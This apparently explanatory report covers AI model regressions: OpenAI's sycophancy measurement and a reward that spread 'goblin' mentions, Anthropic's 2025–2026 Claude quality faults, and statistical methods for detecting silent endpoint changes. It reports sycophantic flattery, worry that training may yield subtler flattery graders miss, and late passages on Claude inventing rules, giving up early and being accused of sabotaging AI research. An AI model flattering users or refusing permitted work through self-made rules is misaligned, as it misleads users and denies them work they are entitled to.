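OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release. It also said that problems with behaviour, including deception and personality, could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. Some updates would go to volunteers first. The company would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

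In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix. But OpenAI has since started measuring sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and its replacement, gpt-5-main, 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials on real conversations, sycophantic responses were 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users.

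OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, which makes a good result less surprising. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that training against sycophancy may teach a model to flatter in ways people do not notice, though it accepts that removing the most obvious flattery was a large improvement in the short term. The figures from real conversations cannot show whether flattery has become subtler, because a grader that misses subtle flattery in a prepared test would probably miss it in real conversations too.

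Public evidence about later default models is less direct. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, for an October 2025 update, introduced a test of emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which simulated users steer long conversations towards trouble. These tests cover some of the worst consequences of sycophancy, but the card's safety section gives no separate score for sycophancy. Neither does the safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the default models released that August. OpenAI may test for it without publishing the results.

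The August 2026 release also shows how OpenAI now handles conflicting evidence. In deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm, 9.9 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke OpenAI's rules, compared with 3.3 per cent for the model it replaced. OpenAI called the increase statistically significant but released the model anyway, because trials with real users had shown no rise in undesirable responses. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate the discrepancy.

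OpenAI had again given more weight to good results from live trials than to a warning. The evidence was better than in April 2025, because OpenAI had looked for harmful responses as well as signs that users were pleased. But dangerous conversations are rare, and a small trial may contain too few of them to reveal a threefold increase.

OpenAI has been stricter with its most powerful models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company introduced alignment evaluations that could block wider use of Astra as a coding agent, even within the company. OpenAI introduced them because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, not because of flattery.

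The promise to announce small updates is easier to check. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* reported that OpenAI's release notes in May 2026 described a change to the model's style, including fewer overly long answers. Soon afterwards, 9to5Mac's *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT's most-used model works again, details here* covered another announced adjustment. OpenAI therefore announces some small changes, but these reports don't show whether it announces all of them.

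### A reward that spread goblins

In April 2025, OpenAI offered a choice of personalities for ChatGPT as one remedy. Training one of them had another unexpected effect, this time mostly comic. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's answers, and the increase continued with later models.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a personality called Nerdy. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward signal for a nerdy style tended to score an answer higher if it contained "goblin" or "gremlin".

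OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, but during training, mentions of goblins became more common at nearly the same relative rate with and without it. OpenAI suspects that some of the model's own answers that mentioned goblins then became examples for further training and reinforced the pattern.

This is better evidence about cause than OpenAI gave for the April update, because here OpenAI measured the behaviour during training and identified a specific reward. The search still took months, even though OpenAI had the weights, the training data and the reward scores. Its engineers found the cause by comparing outputs, much as an outside investigator would, but they could also see how the reward signal scored those outputs, which an outsider could not.

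OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it showed the same behavior. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding product, to suppress mentions of goblins.

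## Degraded answers at Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's customers twice complained for weeks that Claude had got worse. The faults were in the serving stack in August and September 2025, and in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in March and April 2026. Claude's weights stayed the same both times, whereas OpenAI's sycophantic update had changed its model's weights.

After each episode, Anthropic published a postmortem on what had gone wrong. Outsiders can check little in either report because only Anthropic has the server records.

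### Three faults in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults, all of them active in the last days of August.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | The router starts sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers |
| 25 August | A misconfiguration starts corrupting output on TPU servers |
| 26 August | New sampling code exposes a compiler bug |
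| 29 August | A routine load-balancing change increases the misrouting |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| 2 September | Anthropic reverses the misconfiguration |
| 4 September | Anthropic deploys a routing fix and withdraws the new sampling code for Haiku 3.5 |
| 12 September | Anthropic withdraws the sampling code for Opus 3 |
| 16 September | The routing fix reaches all of Anthropic's own service and Vertex AI |
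| 18 September | The routing fix reaches all of Amazon Bedrock |

The misrouted requests went to servers set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once. Those servers gave worse answers to ordinary, shorter requests, though Anthropic did not explain why. Routing was "sticky", meaning the server that handled one request usually got the follow-ups too. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some of them got a string of bad answers, while other users noticed nothing.

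The misconfiguration on the TPU servers, which use Google's AI chips, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

Anthropic's public notices at the time were less complete. In one notice, which Willison quoted, Anthropic said that a change to its serving stack had made Opus 4.1 give worse answers for 56.5 hours between 25 and 28 August, and that it had since reversed the change for that model. The dates match those of the corrupted output. If the fault was the same, Anthropic removed it from Opus 4.1 five days before removing it from Sonnet 4.

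Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log on its status page, listed the misrouting as resolved on 9 September, with 4 September as its last day. But the fix didn't reach every platform until mid-September.

### How the likeliest token disappeared

The compiler bug was the hardest of the faults to find. Anthropic's engineers first noticed signs of it in December 2024, when Claude running on TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, a setting at which it should always choose that token. They added a workaround.

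The error arose because some calculations ran at a different numerical precision from others. Claude calculated token probabilities in a 16-bit format, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to save time, because the TPU's vector processor is built for 32-bit numbers. As a result, two steps that should have identified the same token as the most probable could produce different results.

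A simplified example shows how this can remove a token. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4137. One step rounds this to 0.414 and records it as the maximum. The next step uses the unrounded probabilities and keeps only tokens that reach the maximum. None of them does, so even the most likely token is dropped.

In August 2025 the engineers traced this behaviour to a compiler setting that was working as designed. On 26 August they deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that fixed the mismatch. They also removed the December workaround because they believed they had fixed the problem it addressed.

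The workaround had been hiding another bug. To choose a token, the software must find the most probable candidates, using probabilities spread over many chips. Anthropic used approximate top-k, a fast operation that may make mistakes among the least probable candidates, where they hardly matter. But for certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most probable token.

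In the earlier example, the model continues "The application was" with "approved" 66.5 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. If the bug removes "approved", the probabilities of the other two words rise in proportion, and the model writes "refused" 73 per cent of the time and "withdrawn" 27 per cent. This bug could remove a token however far ahead it was, whereas the rounding differences in the Feynman experiment could reverse only near-ties.

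A customer would still have found the bug hard to reproduce, because other people's traffic helps determine the batch size. Anthropic's engineers struggled too, because the bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether they had switched on their debugging tools.

Anthropic confirmed the bug only for Haiku 3.5. It also withdrew the new code from Opus 3, because users' complaints were consistent with the bug, and from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it never reproduced the bug there. It then switched to an exact version of top-k, which no longer slowed the servers much, and moved some more operations to 32-bit precision.

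InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code. Such a test could give the sampling code a fixed list of probabilities, at many batch sizes, and check that the largest is kept, without judging any of Claude's answers. It might have missed the bug, which depended on the surrounding operations. But Anthropic had seen the same symptom in December, so it had good reason to test for it thoroughly before removing the workaround.

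### One model on three platforms

Customers can use Claude through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. The models run on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Anthropic aims to provide the same quality everywhere, but the faults affected the platforms very differently.

| Fault | Anthropic's own service | Amazon Bedrock | Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
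| Misrouted requests | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests | Under 0.0004% of requests |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | None | None |
| Missing likeliest token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | None | None |

At its peak, misrouting was about 90 times as common on Anthropic's own service as on Bedrock. Two companies using Sonnet 4 could therefore have had very different experiences, depending on where they bought it. An evaluation on one platform would have been a poor guide to quality on another.

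A deployer that could switch from Anthropic's service to Bedrock had a good backup for these faults, even though both ran the same model, but it would have had to notice the problem first. Software that switches automatically usually does so only after an error code or a missed deadline, and these bad answers came with neither. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that use several providers, calls such failures silent. The server reports success and every standard health check passes, so the fault looks like a vague, intermittent loss of "model quality" that nobody can trace to a cause.

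Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, also quoted by InfoQ, wondered whether using three kinds of chip was worth the effect on Anthropic's speed of development and on its customers. Anthropic has to check every change on more combinations of hardware and software. But a single stack shared by all three services could have spread the corrupted output and the compiler bug to Amazon's and Google's customers too.

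### Why the 2025 faults took weeks to find

Users started complaining in early August, but it was late August before Anthropic opened the investigation that found the faults. At first, the company could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. It had some reason for caution because, as Willison noted, complaints that a model has got worse often prove unfounded.

The misrouting was also hard to detect from averages. Suppose Sonnet 4 solved 80 per cent of tasks on the right servers and only 60 per cent on the wrong ones. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, its average success rate would have fallen from 80 to 79.84 per cent. Detecting that fall by comparing random samples from before and after would have taken nearly a million runs in each sample. In the worst hour, the average would have fallen to 76.8 per cent, which would have taken about 2,600 runs in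 each sample to detect. An engineer who suspected the routing could instead have detected the difference by comparing the two kinds of server directly, with about 80 runs on each.

Those success rates are invented, but the calculation shows how much it helps to know which server produced an answer. Anthropic had that information, although its customers did not. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic's staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which seemed routine. Evaluations that ran only on correctly configured servers could not have detected the misrouting.

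Anthropic's evaluations also missed faults because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a coding agent writes a syntax error, sees the error message and corrects it, a test that checks only the finished program records a success, even though the user waited longer and paid for more tokens.

Because the faults overlapped, the complaints were contradictory. Different models failed in different ways, on different platforms and at different rates, so the reports did not point to any one change. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited when its engineers could read customers' conversations, especially those that nobody had reported. The rules protect customers, but they left the engineers without many of the examples they needed to reproduce the faults.

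Other operators have similar trouble. *Ekka* (2026) examined 70 silent errors in open-source software for running language models. The most common symptom, at 43.8 per cent, was output that looked valid but scored worse on standard benchmarks. Bugs in the specialised programs that do a chip's calculations caused 24.5 per cent of the errors. The sample includes only errors that somebody noticed and reported, so the proportions among all silent errors could differ.

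Some customers suspected that Anthropic had reduced Claude's quality to save money. In the post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a developer pointed out that the decline coincided with new usage limits, and asked the company to publish its change logs, routing percentages and rollout times. Anthropic supplied many of these details in its postmortem eight days later. It also stated that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The faults it described are specific enough to explain many of the complaints, but an outsider can't rule out further causes.

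### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Complaints began again in early March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in Claude Code. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and Cowork, a general-purpose agent. They did not affect the API, through which deployers send requests directly to the models.

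| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March | Claude Code's default reasoning effort drops from high to medium |
| 26 March | A change meant to clear old reasoning once starts clearing it on every turn |
| 7 April | Anthropic restores the higher default effort |
| 10 April | Anthropic fixes the reasoning bug |
| 16 April | A new instruction limits the length of Claude's messages |
| 20 April | Anthropic removes the instruction |
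| 23 April | Anthropic publishes the postmortem and resets subscribers' usage limits |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code appeared to freeze. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default and told users in a message inside the product. Users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the default. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

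The bug that discarded reasoning came from an attempt to make old sessions cheaper and faster to resume. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each request, so that the input includes the reasons for previous edits. Anthropic's servers cache this text to avoid processing it again, but remove it after an hour without activity. Anthropic therefore decided to drop most of the old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour.

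After a session had been idle for an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete all but the latest block of reasoning once. Instead, it did so on every later request. If the model wrote five more blocks after the user returned, it should have had six to consult, including the one kept at the start, but it had only the last. A message sent while Claude was using a tool could also remove reasoning from the task in progress. The model kept working but had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working properly, which probably explains why users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

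This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. An internal experiment with message queues made it harder to reproduce. A separate change to the way Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It later asked two of its models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

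The length instruction, meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and no more than 100 in its final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. On one of them, the instruction reduced the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3 per cent.

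The dates help explain why the complaints seemed inconsistent. From 26 March to 7 April, a user who returned to an old session could have had both lower effort and missing reasoning, while a user in a new session had only lower effort. None of the three changes should have affected an up-to-date copy of Claude Code between 10 and 16 April, yet *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the complaints on 14 April. Users were probably describing earlier weeks, and some may not have installed the fix.

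### What outsiders measured in 2026

The most detailed independent evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip company AMD. She analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. According to LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), she found that Claude had shifted from reading files before it acted to editing first, which led to more errors. TechRadar reports that a check for behaviour such as giving up early or asking for unnecessary permission found no cases in early March and about ten a day afterwards.

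Laurenzo also reported that Claude was reasoning less. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team disputed part of this. A February update had hidden Claude's reasoning from the interface and from the files on users' computers, so an analysis of those files could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. He also defended medium effort as a "sweet spot" for most users.

Cherny's objection does not explain the change in Claude's actions, which the files still recorded. The increase after early March also fits the date Anthropic lowered the default effort. But the records came from one company, whose projects or use of Claude may have changed at the same time.

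Laurenzo dated the decline to February, before any of the changes described in Anthropic's postmortem. Cherny mentioned another possible cause, a setting introduced on 9 February that lets the model decide how long to reason, but Anthropic did not include it among the causes. The public evidence is not enough to determine whether the February decline was real.

Claims of a larger decline have less support. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said that his team had measured a 47 per cent drop in the quality of Claude's code. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the measure combined defects, security problems and completed tasks, but does not give the number of tasks or the weighting. Kennedy's figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 3 per cent, which concerns one instruction and one evaluation.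 Nolan also cites the security company Veracode, which found vulnerabilities in 52 per cent of Opus 4.7's coding tasks and 51 per cent of Opus 4.1's. Those figures compare two models and do not measure the effect of the faults in Claude Code.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions a user who claimed that the length instructions remained in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user wrote a script to counter five bad habits and said that the answers improved. InfoQ took this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but because the script targeted all five habits at once, the reported improvement cannot be attributed to any one of them.

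### Whether the 2025 remedies could have caught the 2026 faults

In September 2025 Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on the systems that customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints. It also added a test for unexpected characters, which would catch a Thai greeting in an English answer. In 2026 Anthropic could immediately confirm that the API was working properly. These measures may have helped, although Anthropic did not say whether they did.

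The 2026 problems came from the product built on the API. More sensitive evaluations would not have prevented the change in default effort, because Anthropic had measured a small loss of intelligence and accepted it. The company had misjudged how much speed its customers would give up for better answers.

Continuous checks could have caught the reasoning bug only if they included a session that sat idle for an hour and then resumed. Anthropic described this as a corner case, but it was routine for some users. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) wrote that he had 11 such sessions open at the time and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

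A test for this bug could have moved the clock forward by an hour, sent several messages and checked whether each request still contained the earlier reasoning. This would have been easier than measuring the quality of Claude's work. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) evaluated an automatic, rule-based check for lost content in software that passes conversations between providers' APIs. The check caught 74.9 per cent of 2,129 planted faults and raised no false alarms in 335 cases where the changes were allowed. It also caught 9 of 12 real bugs that the researchers replayed in one sample of requests. A version for Claude Code would have needed a rule allowing only one deletion after an idle hour.

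The more sensitive evaluations that Anthropic promised should have helped most with the length instruction. Anthropic tested the instruction for weeks but left out the evaluation that later revealed the drop. Repeating the original tests might not have helped if they did not include the kinds of task on which performance fell.

The 3 per cent figure is uncertain. If a company tests many lines of a prompt on many evaluations, some scores will fall by chance. The same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, but Anthropic did not say how many runs it did, and confirming such a small drop can take thousands.

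Better tools for handling complaints do not seem to have helped Anthropic respond much faster. It began investigating in early March 2026, again found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation, and published its explanation seven weeks after the first change. Nolan reports that the company's early statements had implied nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Rajesh Jethwa of the consultancy Digiterre told LeadDev that developers most need notices during an incident, even before anyone knows the cause.

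Tests written after an incident may be better at preventing it from recurring than at catching new kinds of incident. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analysed eight weeks of postmortems from a single agent system. Its thousands of tests and hundreds of other checks prevented none of the new kinds of incident, but they stopped 87 per cent from recurring. A person reading the output was the best detector, and the longest-lasting failures arose where simple parts that worked correctly interacted. One system is limited evidence, but Anthropic's reasoning bug also arose where several parts interacted, and users' reports helped the company find it.

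Anthropic's 2026 promises deal more directly with product changes. More of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as customers. The company will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. It will also spend longer testing changes that might make Claude less capable, and will release them gradually.

### Ordinary errors behind variable answers

Most of the causes were ordinary software errors in a router, a server configuration, a compiler and the code that managed a conversation. Once the engineers found these errors, they could correct the code or restore an earlier version.

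Opacity inside the model contributed to the harm from the length instruction. Nobody could calculate from the weights how a 25-word limit would affect the code Claude wrote, even though the instruction itself was readable. The same was true of the lower default effort, although Anthropic had measured its effect before making the change.

Variable answers made the software errors easier to miss. If Claude had always given the same answer to the same prompt, engineers could have sent one prompt to many servers with the same chips and settings and looked for any that answered differently. Because healthy servers also gave different answers, the engineers had to compare success rates. But the reasoning bug was visible in the contents of each request, whether or not the answers varied.

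The 2025 faults came closer to a systemic failure than the GPT-4o update did, because they affected the paid service that other companies build on. Many deployers depended on Anthropic, so one routing mistake reached them all at the same time. Its effect was limited because it touched only a small share of requests for most of August and rarely occurred on Bedrock and Vertex AI. In 2026, the three changes affected deployers who had built agents with Anthropic's toolkit but not those who used the API directly.

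Customers had no good way to tell a provider's fault from their own. Kris Kang of the software company JetBrains told LeadDev that after an unannounced change, developers have to guess whether the problem is in their code, their prompt, the model or the tools. The user StanAngeloff reported in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that they had been adding more and more written rules for Claude since mid-March before looking for other people with the same problem.

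When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it secretly restricted some of Claude's answers about language-model research, to stop people from using Claude to develop other AI models. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the restrictions after two days, admitted that hiding them had been wrong, and said it would tell users in future when it blocked or redirected a request. Anthropic hid these restrictions deliberately, whereas in the earlier episodes secrecy mainly made accidental faults and poor choices harder to recognise.

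In November 2026 users again accused Claude of sabotaging research on AI. Anthropic denied it and attributed some of the behaviour to "overcaution", in which the model invents rules during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. Some of the accusers had relied on Claude's own admissions. РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* quotes the software developer Drew Breunig, who objects that such admissions prove nothing because the model almost always apologises after a failed session, even if its decision was right.

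## Testing from outside whether a provider has changed its model

A deployer that suspects its provider of changing a model can compare the endpoint's answers with those of a trusted copy. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) did this for four of Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 endpoints at nine companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity. Answers from 11 of them differed statistically from those of Meta's own weights.

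A company that hosts somebody else's model may quantize it to save money, or add a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that lets the company recognise its own output later. Only two of the nine companies disclosed such changes. Fireworks said it reused stored answers for similar requests, and Together said it quantized models.

### Comparing two sets of answers

One unexpected answer doesn't show that a provider has changed its model, because an unchanged model's answers also vary. The auditor has to compare two distributions: how often the original model gives each possible answer, and how often the model now being served does. A two-sample test calculates how often chance alone would produce samples at least as different as those observed if the two distributions were the same.

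Counting identical answers does not work well, because two long answers sampled at random almost never match exactly. Gao and colleagues therefore measured partial similarity, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD} = E[k(a,a')] + E[k(b,b')] - 2E[k(a,b)]$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are two answers from the reference model, and $b$ and $b'$ are two answers from the endpoint, all to the same prompt. In simplified form, $k$ is the share of positions where two answers have the same token, and $E$ is an average over many pairs.

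Suppose two reference answers match at 60 per cent of positions on average, and so do two endpoint answers. If a reference answer and an endpoint answer also match at 60 per cent, the MMD is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0. If they match at only 50 per cent, the MMD is 0.2, which suggests the endpoint is running something different.

Two small samples from the same model rarely have an MMD of exactly zero. To see how large an MMD chance alone can produce, the auditor can mix the two sets of answers, split them at random and recalculate the MMD, many times over. The auditor reports a difference if fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits give an MMD at least as large as the original, which makes the false-alarm rate about 5 per cent. An auditor who has the reference model's weights can instead draw many pairs of samples from that model, as Gao and colleagues did in their main tests.

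With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against quantized and watermarked models. In checks on eight unaltered models, it raised false alarms 4 to 7 per cent of the time.

### How far to trust a pass or a fail

Gao and colleagues used a stricter false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for the commercial endpoints and repeated each test on ten samples. They also compared every endpoint with two versions of the reference, one storing each weight in 32 bits and one in 16, and failed an endpoint only if it differed from both. Chance should have accounted for fewer than one of the 11 failures.

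A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure because the test can miss changes. In the simulations, it always detected when the weights of Llama 3.1 8B were rounded to 4 bits, but detected rounding to 8 bits only 8 per cent of the time, barely more often than it raised false alarms. It always detected both in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Testing commercial endpoints was harder still, because most returned text instead of tokens and the researchers had to compare answers character by character.

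The MMD can also be zero for two different models, because it compares the words at each position separately. Suppose one model answers "black cat" half the time and "white dog" the other half, while another answers "black dog" half the time and "white cat" the other half. Both models start with "black" as often as "white" and end with "cat" as often as "dog", so this test cannot distinguish them.

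One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together, which was among the companies tested. The paper discloses this and states that none of the companies knew about the work before publication.

### Changed answers and worse answers

Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model from OpenAI, did. The Perplexity version's answers also varied less than they should have. When prompted three times to continue a text about a book of interviews, it gave the same publisher and year each time, while the details from Meta's weights varied. This could happen if the endpoint ignored the requested temperature, but the test cannot identify the cause.

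A difference also does not show that the answers are worse. On a set of programming problems, sources with a larger MMD between them tended to differ more in accuracy, but MMD explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in the accuracy gap. Two sources can also fail equally often but in different ways.

A test of accuracy can also misrepresent a change in a model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while GPT-3.5's improved greatly. The researchers attributed part of GPT-4's fall to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked.

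Critics objected to the study's coding test, which checked whether the model's output would run unedited. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, so working programs counted as failures and a change of format looked like a loss of ability. But the new format would have caused a real failure for a deployer whose software ran the output directly.

The study showed how much a deployer's results could change if its requests moved automatically to the newer version. It did not uncover a secret update, because OpenAI had openly labelled the two versions as different.

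### Tracking token probabilities

A single audit using model equality testing costs less than $1 for one endpoint and one set of prompts, but repeating it every hour is not cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a much cheaper method for endpoints that return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer.

The method sends a one-letter prompt, "x", and asks for a single token. The endpoint returns the logarithms of the probabilities of up to 20 candidates. These fluctuate from one request to the next, so the researchers average each token's value over many requests and compare two periods:

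$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$ in the first and second period, and $n$ is the number of tokens. Random splits of the data again show how large $S$ can become by chance.

One token can reveal a change because most changes to a model alter all of its weights, and therefore the probabilities after almost any prompt. To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small models, some barely different from the original. The detection score below is the chance that a method rates an altered model as more different from the original than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

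| Method | Detection score | Hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 0.67 | $146 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |

Tracking probabilities is mostly just cheaper than using the algebra questions, since the margins of error of the two scores overlap. However, it could detect the change in a model after a single step of further training on one conversation, which few users would notice.

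The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They flagged a change only if $S$ jumped far above its usual level for that endpoint and exceeded 1.0, meaning the tokens' probabilities had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
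|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic and DeepSeek | 9 | 0 | 0 |

All but three of the changes affected models with public weights. The company hosting such a model can alter the copy it runs, though a customer might expect the model to stay the same because the published files do. The strict threshold would have missed small changes, so detecting none at OpenAI does not prove that it changed nothing.

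Chauvin and colleagues asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. Without the companies' records, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 37 changes were new weights, new hardware or something trivial. On one Chutes endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts text into tokens.

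### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Many endpoints do not return probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) presents a method for these endpoints that needs only the first token of each answer. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to come first.

The method works at temperatures ($T$) close to zero, where a small difference in score greatly changes the probabilities. Suppose the two tokens are tied and an update gives one of them a lead of 0.01 in score. At $T=1$, that token's probability rises from 50 to 50.25 per cent, which would take an enormous number of requests to detect. At $T=0.01$, it rises from 50 to 73 per cent. But if the token had already led by a full point, its probability at $T=0.01$ would be practically 100 per cent before and after the update, so the test would not detect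 the change. Chauvin and colleagues proved more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes ever easier to detect on a tied prompt and almost impossible to detect on any other.

Rounding makes exact ties fairly common, though they would otherwise be very rare, and small numerical differences between batches can tip a near-tie either way. The method therefore relies on the run-to-run variability that interferes with most tests. On a fully deterministic server, the prompts would not give two different answers at temperature zero. But a customer would hardly need the method there, because any change in the answer to a fixed prompt would show that something had changed.

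To find border inputs, the researchers send very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one first word. They then collect 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a baseline. Each later check needs only three new answers per prompt. If a prompt used to produce two words about equally often and now always produces the same one, something has probably changed.

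In laboratory tests, this method reached a detection score of 0.9 and cost about $2.20 a year for hourly checks. A version of model equality testing run at temperature zero cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. Tracking probabilities remains cheaper where an endpoint allows it.

Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together confirmed one of them in its public change log. On 29 January 2026, the company began sending requests for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 to Ministral 3 14B, a different model twice the size. Two other changes, to DeepSeek V3 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, may have been similar replacements.

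The confirmed case is the best evidence that these methods find real changes at commercial providers, because the researchers could check the result against the company's record. They had no record for most of the other reported changes, so the number of false alarms in ordinary use is still uncertain.

### When a provider hides the evidence

When Chauvin and colleagues tested 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, only 23 per cent returned token probabilities. A provider can also make monitoring more expensive without hiding anything. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter, though not through its own service, so OpenRouter customers had to pay for 16 tokens to run a check that had needed only one.

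The border method fails if the customer cannot see the model's first token. On two Amazon endpoints for OpenAI's open models, the model reasoned before answering and Amazon withheld the reasoning, so the researchers could not apply the method. The method also needs a low temperature, because a tied prompt loses most of its sensitivity at an ordinary one, but several of the current models that Suzuki tested reject a setting of zero.

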